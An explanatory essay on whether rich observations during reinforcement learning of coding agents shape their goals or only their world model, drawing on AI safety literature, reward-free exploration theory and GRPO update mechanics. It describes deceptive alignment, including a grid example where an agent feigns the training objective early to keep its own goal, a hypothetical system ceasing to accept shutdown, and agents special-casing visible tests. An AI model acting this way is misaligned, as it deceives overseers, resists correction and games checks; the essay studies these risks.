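# Whether rich observations in long episodes constrain an agent's goals or only its world model

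## What does an agent see in a long episode, and what is it scored on?

An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result comes back as text, which the model processes before writing the next command. Developers improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring program grades each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more probable. On long tasks, the file contents, error messages and test results can run to many thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), while the grade is often a single number at the end.

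It is an open question whether all that text constrains the agent's goals or only its beliefs about its environment. If it constrains goals, longer and richer tasks should rule out more of the goals that the developers did not intend. Otherwise, the same tasks would produce an agent that understands its environment very well but may still pursue any goal that earns the same grades.

### A repair in sixteen turns

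Suppose a coding agent has to fix a small billing library. The function that divides a bill among several people loses a cent or more whenever the amount does not divide evenly. The set-up follows the one that Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) used in *ECHO* to train terminal agents at Microsoft Research. The agent gets up to 16 turns, unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) run when it has finished, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. The example also assumes, independently of *ECHO*, that the agent can open and run the twelve tests in the repository but never sees the tests that decide its score.

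| Turn | Action | Observation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List all files | `README.md`, `billing/split.py`, `tests/test_split.py` | – |
| 2 | Open `split.py` | `def split(cents, n): return [cents // n] * n` | – |
| 3 | Run the visible tests | `assert 999 == 1000`; 1 failed, 11 passed | – |
| 4 | Open `README.md` | "Release checks live in a separate repository." | – |
| 5–6 | Search for code that uses the function | Three matching files | – |
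| 7 | Edit: `shares[0] += total % n` | File saved | – |
| 8 | Run the visible tests | `NameError: name 'total' is not defined` | – |
| 9 | Edit: replace `total` with `cents` | File saved | – |
| 10 | Run the visible tests | 12 passed | – |
| 11–15 | Try other amounts, such as `split(1001, 3)` | `[335, 333, 333]` and similar | – |
| 16 | Declare the task finished | None | – |
| After the end | – | – | Hidden tests pass: 1 |

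An *observation* is anything the environment returns to the agent. The only entry in the last column is an *outcome reward*, a single score given when the attempt ends.

Real logs are longer, and observations take up a larger share of them. In the recorded coding runs used in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (Zou, Wang and Hao, 2026), observations make up 69 per cent of the tokens on average. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at around 84 per cent of an average turn for SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, though only in preliminary experiments. The figures come from different agents and different tasks, so the gap between them means little. By either figure, most of the text the network processes is text the agent did not write.

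Terminal output can be long and still omit much of the machine's state. Shrivastava and colleagues describe it as a lossy projection of that state, which includes exit codes, file contents and test failures, but not the whole file system, the running processes or any hidden part of the task. In the billing example, the hidden tests are one such part.

The score has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less when most attempts end alike. With the smaller of their two Qwen3 models, Shrivastava and colleagues often saw fewer than 15 per cent of attempts succeed, so most of those long episodes scored zero.

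### Policy, world model and learned goal

One complete attempt, from the first prompt to the final score, is an *episode*, and its full record is a *trajectory*. Lindenbauer and colleagues write each turn as a triple of reasoning r, action a and observation o. If τₜ₋₁ stands for the prompts together with every turn before turn t, the agent's next step is a draw from a probability distribution:

(rₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | τₜ₋₁)

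Here π is the *policy*, the trained network treated as a rule that turns everything read so far into probabilities for the next action. The environment produces the observations, which appear to the right of the bar as part of the policy's input. A training algorithm can therefore train only the agent's choice of commands and ignore how well the network would have predicted the traceback (the error report a program prints when it crashes).

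The network's *world model* is what it has learned about how its environment behaves, including the results of its own actions. For the billing agent, this would include the fact that Python stops with an error when code uses an undefined name. A *learned goal* is the outcome that a trained agent competently pursues, including in situations unlike those it was trained in.

Some agents use separate learned models to predict the environment and to estimate reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet. Its transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state of the environment from the last state and an action. Its reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates how much reward a state would bring. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses the estimated rewards to refine its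 plan. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model in such an agent has a systematic bias, a better transition model can do harm, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

A coding agent built on one language model has no parts with such labels. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as planning towards goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes, and they leave open how far existing single-network policies do this. Some may not do it at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A trained network could likewise consist mostly of habits that score well. The behavioural definition of a learned goal avoids part of this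 problem because it depends only on what the agent competently brings about, but whether beliefs and goals are really separate inside one network remains a hard question.

### Direction of fit

One way philosophers distinguish beliefs from goals goes back to a passage in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes in full. A man walks round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists read "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct the word. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine".

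Later writers took the two lists as models of belief and desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reading spread from 1975 onwards, but Anscombe was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens and did not mention mental states such as beliefs or desires. But the later reading is the one relevant to trained agents.

Michael Smith stated this idea more exactly in 1994, in a passage that Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and criticise in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. On Smith's account, a belief that p, where p is any claim about the world, tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to survive the same perception, and it disposes its holder to make p true.

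The log contains an example of each half of the account. At turn 7 the agent edits the file as though the variable `total` existed. The traceback at turn 8 contradicts that assumption, and at turn 9 the agent no longer acts on it. The agent also appears to aim for the shares to add up to the bill. The output at turn 3, `assert 999 == 1000`, contradicts this aim in the sense that the shares do not add up, but the aim persists and the mismatch prompts the next thirteen turns of work.

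Sobel and Copp's criticisms complicate this picture. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because she takes the appearance to be an illusion. A perception displaces a belief only if the person trusts the perception. An agent could likewise dismiss a failing test as unreliable and carry on. Some desires also give way to facts. Sobel and Copp describe a fan who roots for a team only until it starts to lose. Their deeper objection is that the account is circular, because saying which perceptions count as contrary evidence requires saying which of them the subject believes, and belief is what the account was meant to explain. Terminal output only partly avoids this problem. It is text rather than a belief, but its effect still depends on how the network interprets it.

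So direction of fit describes a tendency, which is enough to pose the question about training. It also comes with a theory of what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) credits Smith with a clear statement of the view that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p. That fits the behavioural notion of a learned goal. The same article describes a rival theory, from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. Applied to the billing agent, Schroeder's theory would direct attention to the hidden tests and the algorithm that learns from their result, whatever the trained network later pursues. Questions about misdirected goals are mostly about that later behaviour, so the action-based view is more useful here.

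### One score, many goals

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red and the reward is 1 for reaching a door. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in every training maze. Agents with these goals behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, where an agent that learned the first goal goes to a door and one that learned the second goes just as competently to the red objects.

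An agent could earn the final 1 in the billing example by aiming at a correct function, at passing whatever tests its work will meet, or at the recorded score for its own sake. It could also have *beyond-episode goals*, which concern outcomes after the end of the episode on which it is scored. It might aim at a library that still works for its users next year, or at a future in which the developers deploy the agent widely, and a sound repair today serves either aim. The most worrying case is what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable agent with a different goal behaves during training just as an aligned agent would.

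The score excludes some goals. An agent that wanted only to finish quickly would stop at turn 1 and get a 0. An agent that wanted only to pass the visible tests with the least effort might write a special case for 1000 cents and three people, pass all twelve, and fail the hidden ones. But the score cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions, or to actions that score equally well, in every training episode.

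It therefore matters whether observations can help distinguish between the candidate goals. The traceback at turn 8 does not seem to help. Code that crashes is useless to an agent whether it wants a correct function, a high score or a wide deployment, so it would make the same correction at turn 9 in each case. If most observations are like that one, a long episode refines the agent's beliefs without narrowing down the candidate goals. But some observations might put agents with different goals in situations where they would act differently and receive different scores as a result.

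### Context, target, evidence

An observation could affect the trained agent through more than one mechanism, and arguments about its influence go wrong when they run these together.

In every episode, observations serve as context. For example, a traceback enters the network's input and changes the probabilities for the next action, and the agent renames a variable. The network's weights change only afterwards, when the training algorithm uses the score to make the agent's actions more or less probable. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the standard method, in which observation tokens receive no direct training signal. Their influence on the weights is indirect but possibly large, because they help determine which actions the agent takes, and the algorithm can reinforce only actions that the agent took.

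Developers can also use observations as training targets. The loss mask determines which tokens of a trajectory are targets, and it normally includes only the agent's own output. ECHO, a method proposed by Shrivastava and colleagues, includes the terminal's output as well, so the network also learns to predict what its commands will produce. An ECHO update would raise the probability of the `NameError` line after the faulty edit at turn 7 and the test command at turn 8. The update changes the weights directly, even in episodes that end with a score of 0. It appears to train a prediction about the environment and not a preference among outcomes, although the same weights also determine the agent's actions.

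Observations can also serve as *evidence* from which the agent infers something the terminal never displayed. This use depends on context too, but the conclusion matters more than the immediate reaction. The README at turn 4 mentions release checks in a separate repository. An agent could infer that its work will be scored with tests it cannot see, which would explain why it keeps trying other amounts at turns 11 to 15, when all the visible tests already pass. Ngo and colleagues use the term *situational awareness* for the ability to apply such knowledge about one's own circumstances, including which behaviour human supervisors are looking for and how they probably train the system. An agent that has worked out what its scorer rewards may adopt that as its aim or treat it as one more fact about the environment, useful for whatever it was already pursuing. In the billing library, both agents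 would act the same way at turns 11 to 15.

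## Why would evidence correct beliefs but not goals?

According to a well-known argument in AI safety, observations correct an agent's beliefs but not its goals. A false belief makes the agent's plans fail whatever its goal is, but a plan for reaching the wrong goal can still succeed.

### "Reality hits back"

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. One item on the list compares learning what the world is like with acquiring a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The item breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

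1. Questions about what the environment is like, or which actions have which effects, have something like a single right answer.
2. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions. These raise the loss (the number that training reduces), and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, then repairs the belief or the faulty way of forming beliefs.
3. Utility functions have no single right answer. Many different ones are coherent, and an agent that reflected on its own would often find no reason to give it up.
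4. Training does not push against a goal that agrees with the loss on the cases tested but departs from it elsewhere.
5. So once an agent's abilities start to carry over to very unfamiliar situations, they carry over further than its alignment, meaning the match between its goals and the intended ones.

Yudkowsky says of beliefs that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". The traceback at turn 8 of the billing example corrects a belief in this way, but no line of output corrects the goal of an agent that repairs the library only because it wants its developers to deploy it widely.

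The argument is partly that the environment determines which beliefs are true, and almost any interaction with it can expose a false one. The right goal is the one the developers intended, and an agent can go through thousands of interactions without any of them testing whether it has that goal.

Errors in the training signal therefore do more damage to an agent's goals than to its skills. Suppose the hidden tests in the billing example mistakenly reward the wrong way of rounding. The agent still learns to search a repository, interpret error messages and edit files, because those skills help with almost any task, but it does not learn to aim at correct bills. Skills also tend to improve together. A fault in reasoning that spoils the agent's debugging will probably spoil its arithmetic too, so training has many chances to correct it. Training has fewer chances to correct indifference to customers,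 because that indifference does not make the agent any worse at Python.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well". He argues that systems can learn to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks, so they develop the same abilities even if they start in different places. In his view, what a system optimizes for can vary independently of those abilities, and nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers prefer.

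Soares imagines a team that trains a system in many simulated games. The team teaches it to accept shutdown, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, to answer moral questions correctly and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. The system then becomes able to master fields far outside its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It still avoids wishful thinking, because that was a lesson in accuracy, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

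The premises above imply only that observations leave a wrong goal uncorrected, which is not enough to show that the shutdown training fails. Soares also claims that growing ability will break good conduct that training had already established. Someone could accept the argument about evidence but doubt this further claim.

One can also object that a well exists only relative to a training procedure, which developers choose. If they score an agent's conduct in many situations, their feedback becomes more detailed as the agent improves. For instance, once a coding agent stops writing special cases for the visible tests, it starts to lose points for subtler shortcuts. The objection is a good one for conduct within the range of situations that developers test, but their feedback cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same conduct throughout that range and different conduct outside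 it.

Both authors also appeal to human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Yet humans who understand this still use contraception. Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which responds to the claim that gradient descent will create an inner process that gains abilities much faster than training can insert them, as evolution supposedly did with human minds. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it "quite a leap" to stop using evolution even as an illustration, since the same standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases.

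Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison more modestly, as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their caution seems about right. Human evolution shows that selection for one result can produce a competent agent that wants another, but it is weak evidence of how often gradient descent does so, especially in language models. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal, whereas a language model has usually been trained on descriptions of what people want before it is trained as an agent.

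### One map, two goals

The separation between facts and goals is easiest to see in an environment small enough to write out in full. One example is a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. An episode lasts four moves. Reward L gives the agent 1 for every move that ends in square 1, and reward R gives it 1 for every move that ends in square 5.

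| Square | Moving left leads to | Moving right leads to | Best first move under L (total reward) | Best first move under R (total reward) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Left (4) | Right (1) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Left (4) | Right (2) |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Left (3) | Right (3) |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | Left (2) | Right (4) |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Left (1) | Right (4) |

The second and third columns contain everything there is to know about how this environment behaves. They are the same for both rewards, but the best first move is the opposite in every square. The calculation behind the last two columns uses the Bellman optimality equation, which for this grid is

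Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Vₕ₊₁(s′)

Here s is the current square, a is the move, and s′ is the next square according to the transition table. Qₕ(s, a) is the total reward from making the move at step h and acting as well as possible afterwards, and Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the highest total still available from s′. In square 3 at the start of an episode, under reward L, moving left gives 0 + 3 = 3 and moving right gives 0 + 1 = 1. Under reward R, moving left gives 1 and moving right gives 3. The transition table affects these totals only through s′, and the goal affects them only through r.

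Ten moves, one for each entry, are enough to learn the whole table. A thousand more would confirm the entries but give no evidence for L over R or R over L.

False beliefs are different because observations can contradict them whatever the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has the two entries for square 3 the wrong way round, so that it expects to reach square 4 by moving left. An agent that wants to reach square 1 then moves right and lands in square 4, while one that wants to reach square 5 moves left and lands in square 2. If they don't correct the error, both go back and forth in the middle of the grid and earn 0 instead of 3. Each agent's observation contradicts its table, and the same correction helps both.

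### Planning for any reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for environments with S states, A possible actions and H steps per episode. The environment may be random, so the transition table contains probabilities. Each action in each state earns a reward between 0 and 1.

The learner works in two phases. During exploration, it acts and records which states follow which actions, but receives no rewards. During planning, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a good policy from its records alone. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best achievable.

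Jin and colleagues show that there is an algorithm which, with probability at least 1 − p, produces ε-optimal policies for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing earlier results. The number of exploration episodes it needs is at most

c · [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε], where ι = log(SAH/(pε))

and c is a fixed constant. The number of reward functions does not appear in the bound. Once the records are good enough, the learner can plan for a thousandth reward without another episode.

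To collect such records, the algorithm sets its own temporary rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an existing reinforcement learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of these policies and estimates the transition probabilities from the results. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they add almost nothing to the expected total reward under any reward function.

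Jin and colleagues also prove that every reward-free method needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. A learner that knows its reward in advance needs about SAH²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Preparing for every possible reward therefore takes about S times as many episodes as preparing for one. Their motivation was reward design, not misaligned goals. They point out that engineers often design rewards by trial and error, and that repeating the exploration for each new attempt wastes data. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives the same motivation.

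The set-up has a simple consequence for what the records can reveal about the goal. The exploration algorithm never sees the reward function r, so the probability of collecting a particular dataset D is the same whatever r is. If nothing links r to the transition probabilities in advance, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / P(D) = P(r)

The dataset is enough to plan well for every reward and is no evidence at all about which reward applies.

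A terminal does not satisfy that condition, because its output can contain text about the scoring, such as the README's mention of release checks. The environments in the theorem are also small enough to represent in a table, whereas a terminal has far too many possible states for a bound containing S² to be useful in practice.

Larger environments require some assumption about their structure, and the choice matters a great deal. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites an earlier proof that reward-free exploration can need a number of episodes exponential in H when the value of acting optimally is a linear function of known features. The paper's own algorithm assumes instead that the transition probabilities are a linear mixture of known components, and it explores by seeking out the actions whose results are most uncertain. So an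 agent on long tasks may be unable to prepare for every goal. If it learns mainly what its rewarded tasks require, its training objective will influence its world model even where its observations provide no information about its goal.

The theorem also concerns an algorithm that keeps its reward function separate from its transition table. It shows that complete knowledge of an environment is compatible with any goal. In a single network, the same weights may encode both the goal and the world model, so the theorem cannot show that gradient descent leaves the network's goal unchanged.

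### Two ways to take in the objective

Even if most observations are neutral between goals, an agent can still learn about the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen and credit the distinction to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

In *internalization*, training adjusts the learned goal towards the training objective until the agent reliably pursues that objective in new situations too. In *modelling the objective*, the agent learns what the training objective is as part of its world model, but its own goal may differ from that objective.

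The two outcomes tend to have different sources. An agent internalizes information through weight updates, as the training algorithm strengthens whatever produced high scores. Information that it models can also come from its inputs, as with the README.

However, Hubinger and colleagues note that weight updates can also introduce information about the objective without making it part of the agent's goal. For example, training might give an agent better expectations about which tasks it will face. If a billing agent's weights encode "hidden tests usually include awkward amounts", that is still a belief about its scoring, even though the agent learned it through gradient descent.

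They illustrate the danger with a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The developers can modify the agent only after each of the first two of five episodes, and the agent knows all these rules. If it goes to B in either of those episodes, an update replaces its goal with the training objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. Better knowledge of the training objective therefore helps the agent keep its own goal, even though the example assumes that one early visit to B is enough for training to correct that goal completely.

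Gradient descent changes an agent in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn to model the training objective before those steps have changed its goal much, particularly if it can carry memories from one episode to the next. An agent that internalizes the objective needs all of it in its weights, while one that models the objective can look up parts of it in the environment during each episode. If training favours compact solutions, informative observations could therefore make modelling more likely. Time pressure makes it less likely, because an agent with a different goal has to use computation to infer the objective and look for chances to depart from it. Hubinger and colleagues do not know how large either effect would be. Once an agent has a model of the objective, later updates could change its goal, make its goal refer to that model, or leave its goal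 as it was.

### How far beliefs and goals really differ

Gradient descent corrects a false belief only if the belief affects something the loss measures, so it is misleading to say that "reality" corrects beliefs during training. When language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, the loss covers a very wide range of beliefs, far more than an outcome reward covers.

Suppose the billing agent believes that Python's `//` operator rounds towards zero, when it actually rounds down. The two rules give the same answer for an ordinary bill, so the belief never reduces the agent's reward there. They differ only for negative amounts, such as refunds, where `-1000 // 3` gives -334 rather than -333. If no training episode includes a refund, the agent can keep a belief that is right on the training cases but wrong beyond them, which is the pattern Yudkowsky attributes to goals.

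The difference between beliefs and goals becomes clearer after training, when the agent encounters its first refund. It expects -333 but sees -334, which gives it a reason to correct its belief whatever its goals are. It can do so without anyone updating its weights. By contrast, an agent that learned to aim at passing tests rather than at correct bills will eventually encounter a repository where the tests pass but the customers' bills are wrong. It may notice both facts, but the work is finished by its own standard. Even if it examined its goals, it would judge them by the goals it already has.

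The argument is therefore strongest when it relies on this ability to self-correct more than on what a loss function can influence. Long episodes give an agent many chances to discover that a belief is false, but far fewer observations that would lead it to reject its goal by its own standards.

Many aims do respond to evidence, though, because they are means to something else. An agent might try to pass the visible tests because it thinks they decide its score. When it learns about the hidden tests, it tries to pass those instead. The argument therefore has to be about the goals that such aims serve. Goals can also refer to facts that the agent does not yet know. If an agent wants whatever the library's maintainers intend, a note about their rounding policy changes what it tries to achieve. Rich observations are then very useful for working out what to do, but only because training has already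 given the agent that goal.

Training does push against wrong goals to some extent, because reward acts on conduct much as prediction error acts on beliefs. An agent that writes a special case for 1000 cents fails the hidden tests, and the algorithm makes that conduct less likely. If developers scored honesty in half of all episodes, updates would act on honesty as directly as they act on coding skill. This might be enough correction for an agent that never leaves familiar situations.

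But an agent's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its goals, so correcting the behaviour does not determine which of them changes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an update after a mistake could improve an agent's planning until its mistakes are no longer detectable, without bringing its goal any closer to the training objective. Similarly, the billing agent that loses points for a special case might come to value correct code, or it might only learn that hidden tests catch special cases. Either change raises its score. Elsewhere in the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky makes the general point that developers have no systematic way to put information into a network's inner goals, as opposed to its outer behaviour.

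The quality of the signal also matters. The MIRI essay adds that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A network that accurately learns their ratings also learns these errors, and it can also earn high ratings by deceiving the raters. A Python traceback is harder to influence this way. Automated tests fall in between, because flattery doesn't change their results but they may still pass bad code.

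### Judging outcomes and pursuing them

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues the opposite. He was responding to a conjecture in a paper on training language models from human feedback that a reward model (a network that scores outputs) usually generalizes better than the policy that produces them. Millidge thinks this holds widely, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about.

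Part of Millidge's evidence is that reward models are often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large language model. He infers that values are fairly simple to represent once a model understands the world, and that language models learn them with little extra effort because people write about them so much. Soares does not find this reassuring. He expects systems to get better at answering moral questions as they get better at answering questions in general, and compares them to chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. An enhanced chimpanzee that came to understand genetic fitness would not be any more likely to remove its own hunger as a result. The small reward layer is good evidence that modelling human values takes little extra machinery, but it does not show that a system has internalized them.

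Millidge also appeals to the general rule that checking something is easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* gives this some experimental support. It trained an evaluator with human supervision on easier mathematics problems, such as levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark, and found that the evaluator could effectively score candidate solutions to harder problems at levels 4 and 5. Mathematics is a favourable case because whether a solution is correct does not depend on anyone's values. For plans that act on the world, Yudkowsky denies that humans can inspect an AI's output and tell whether the consequences will be good. Even if checking such a plan is easier than devising it, checking could still be too hard for humans.

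Millidge also says that uncertainty is easier for an evaluator to handle than for an agent. An evaluator can assume that unfamiliar outcomes are bad, whereas an agent has to explore in the right way to achieve anything in an unpredictable world. This is sensible advice for developers who can choose the evaluator, but it helps less when an agent has already learned the wrong goal, because its caution would serve that goal.

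His comparison with children has a similar weakness. He observes that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. This shows that having a goal does not require much ability. But children judge what they want by their own standards, so the comparison doesn't show whether their goal is the one somebody else meant them to have.

Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "alignment". Millidge mostly means the ability to evaluate outcomes as humans would, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean that those evaluations determine what the agent does. An agent could be very good at evaluating outcomes as humans would and still have only modelled the objective, in the terms of Hubinger and colleagues.

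Millidge recognises the gap. He thinks it is trivial to make an agent plan for a specified value function if the agent chooses actions by predicting their results with an explicit model. But he does not fully understand how developers would instil values in the parts of an agent that act without such planning. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores as good.

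His optimism therefore fits some designs better than others. PlaNet has separate transition and reward models, so its developers could replace the reward model with a good evaluator, and its planner would use whatever they put there. A coding agent built on a single language model has no separate reward model to replace. It may be able to predict much of what its developers would approve of, but only weight updates can make those predictions govern its actions.

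## What does standard reinforcement learning do with observations?

Standard reinforcement learning uses observations as context, not as training targets, and one update on the billing task shows how this works. The example uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and Shrivastava and colleagues used for their terminal agents.

### One update from sixteen attempts

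GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times with the same weights. Shrivastava and colleagues used 16 attempts per task. The attempts differ because the network draws each token at random from its probabilities. Suppose that the hidden tests pass in 2 of the 16. GRPO gives attempt i an *advantage*, which measures how far its reward rᵢ lies above or below the group's average:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

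Here μ is the mean reward of the group, 2/16 = 0.125, and σ is the standard deviation, √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.3307. The two possible advantages are therefore

- (1 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ +2.65 for each success
- (0 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ −0.38 for each failure

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 when computing σ gives +2.56 and −0.37. With either convention, the two large positive numbers and the fourteen small negative ones sum to zero.

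Every token the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out. The direction of the weight update is

g = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ Âᵢ ∇ log π(xᵢₜ | xᵢ,<ₜ)

In this formula, xᵢₜ is token t of attempt i, and xᵢ,<ₜ is everything before it. The term ∇ log π(xᵢₜ | xᵢ,<ₜ) is the change in the weights that would raise that token's probability fastest. The loss mask mᵢₜ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for the prompt and the observations, and N is the number of tokens the agent wrote across the group.

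The full algorithm also divides each token's current probability by its probability when the agent sampled the attempt, and stops rewarding further change once this ratio leaves a narrow band. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the network. Neither addition turns observations into training targets.

At turn 9, the agent replaces `total` with `cents`. Suppose the network gave the token `cents` a probability of 0.30. Before division by N, the update changes the network's raw score for that token by Â × (1 − 0.30), which is +1.85 in a successful attempt and −0.26 in a failed one. The corresponding change for the token `NameError`, which Python printed at turn 8, is 0 in both attempts because its mask is 0.

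### Why the mask leaves observations out

The mask follows from the mathematics of maximizing expected reward. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is a product of factors from the agent and factors from the environment:

p(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | τₜ₋₁) · P(oₜ | τₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here aₜ includes the agent's reasoning at turn t, and P is the environment's own probability of returning observation oₜ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the π terms depend on the network's weights. Python prints the same traceback whatever the weights are, so its term has a gradient of zero:

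∇ log p(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | τₜ₋₁)

Maximizing reward alone therefore gives no reason to train the network to predict the traceback. Engineers who forget the mask add a term that is not in the derivation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says never to train on tokens the model did not write and calls the result of doing so "nonsense gradients".

If the billing example had no mask, the traceback in a failed attempt would get an advantage of −0.38, and the update would make the network less likely to predict an error message that Python actually printed. In a successful attempt, the same message would get +2.65, so what the network learned about Python would depend on whether the hidden tests passed. The prediction loss in ECHO avoids this problem because it makes the printed text more probable in every attempt.

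Experiments with search agents, whose observations are retrieved documents, support the mask, although the effect can be small. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 36.07 on seven question-answering benchmarks with the documents masked and 34.53 without, though its scores on two of the benchmarks were identical. *Search-R1* (2025) also reports steadier training and better results with the mask. These comparisons show that applying the agent's advantages to documents does some harm, but they do not test whether predicting observations with a separate loss would help.

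Developers often use the same mask before reinforcement learning, when they train a model to imitate recorded trajectories. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, describe this as a rarely tested convention. Observations make up about 45 per cent of the tokens in their set of 50,000 terminal trajectories, so masking them leaves almost half of the text without a training signal of its own.

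But the mask does not hide observations from the training process. To compute how the weights should change to make `cents` more probable at turn 9, the algorithm works backwards through everything in the network that contributed to that token, including the network's representation of the traceback. The update can therefore change how the network reads tracebacks, for example by making it more reliable at picking out the name of the undefined variable. Reading an error message well is a different skill from predicting it, which may be why Shrivastava and colleagues found that GRPO alone improved task success but barely improved the prediction of terminal output.

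### How behaviour gets its credit

The attempt in the billing example succeeded, so GRPO gives each of its actions an advantage of +2.65. The faulty edit at turn 7 gets the same advantage as its repair at turn 9, because GRPO does not use the traceback at turn 8 to score them differently.

Comparing attempts does part of this. The table shows the total advantage for each of four kinds of behaviour, using invented counts of how often each occurred.

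| Behaviour | Among 2 successes | Among 14 failures | Sum of advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing all files at turn 1 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Trying amounts other than 1000 cents | 2 | 4 | +3.78 |
| Writing a special case for the visible test | 0 | 6 | −2.27 |
| Using `total`, then repairing it | 1 | 7 | 0 |

A positive sum means that the update tends to make the behaviour more common, though this is only approximate because the same behaviour can occur in different contexts and take different numbers of tokens. For the identical command at turn 1, the cancellation is exact because every attempt starts from the same prompt, so the sixteen pushes differ only in size and sign, and they add up to zero. The repaired mistake also gets no net push because it is as common among the failures as among the successes. An error that the agent always corrects may not lower its reward.

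The same applies to goals. Suppose the agent wants its developers to deploy it widely, and this goal guides it in all sixteen attempts. Like the command at turn 1, the goal is then present in both the successes and the failures, so differences in reward give no basis for strengthening or weakening it. An update might still disturb the goal as a side effect, because the same weights encode many things. But GRPO can select against a goal only if, among the attempts it compares, those that act on the goal more strongly tend to get lower rewards.

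Observations can help create such differences. If the README leads the agent to think about unseen tests in some attempts, it may try other amounts in those attempts and settle for passing the visible tests in the rest. The reward then favours whatever produced the more careful work. The observation influences the update by making the agent's behaviour vary, and the reward determines which variation is kept. But the more careful behaviour does not show whether the update changed the agent's goal or only its beliefs.

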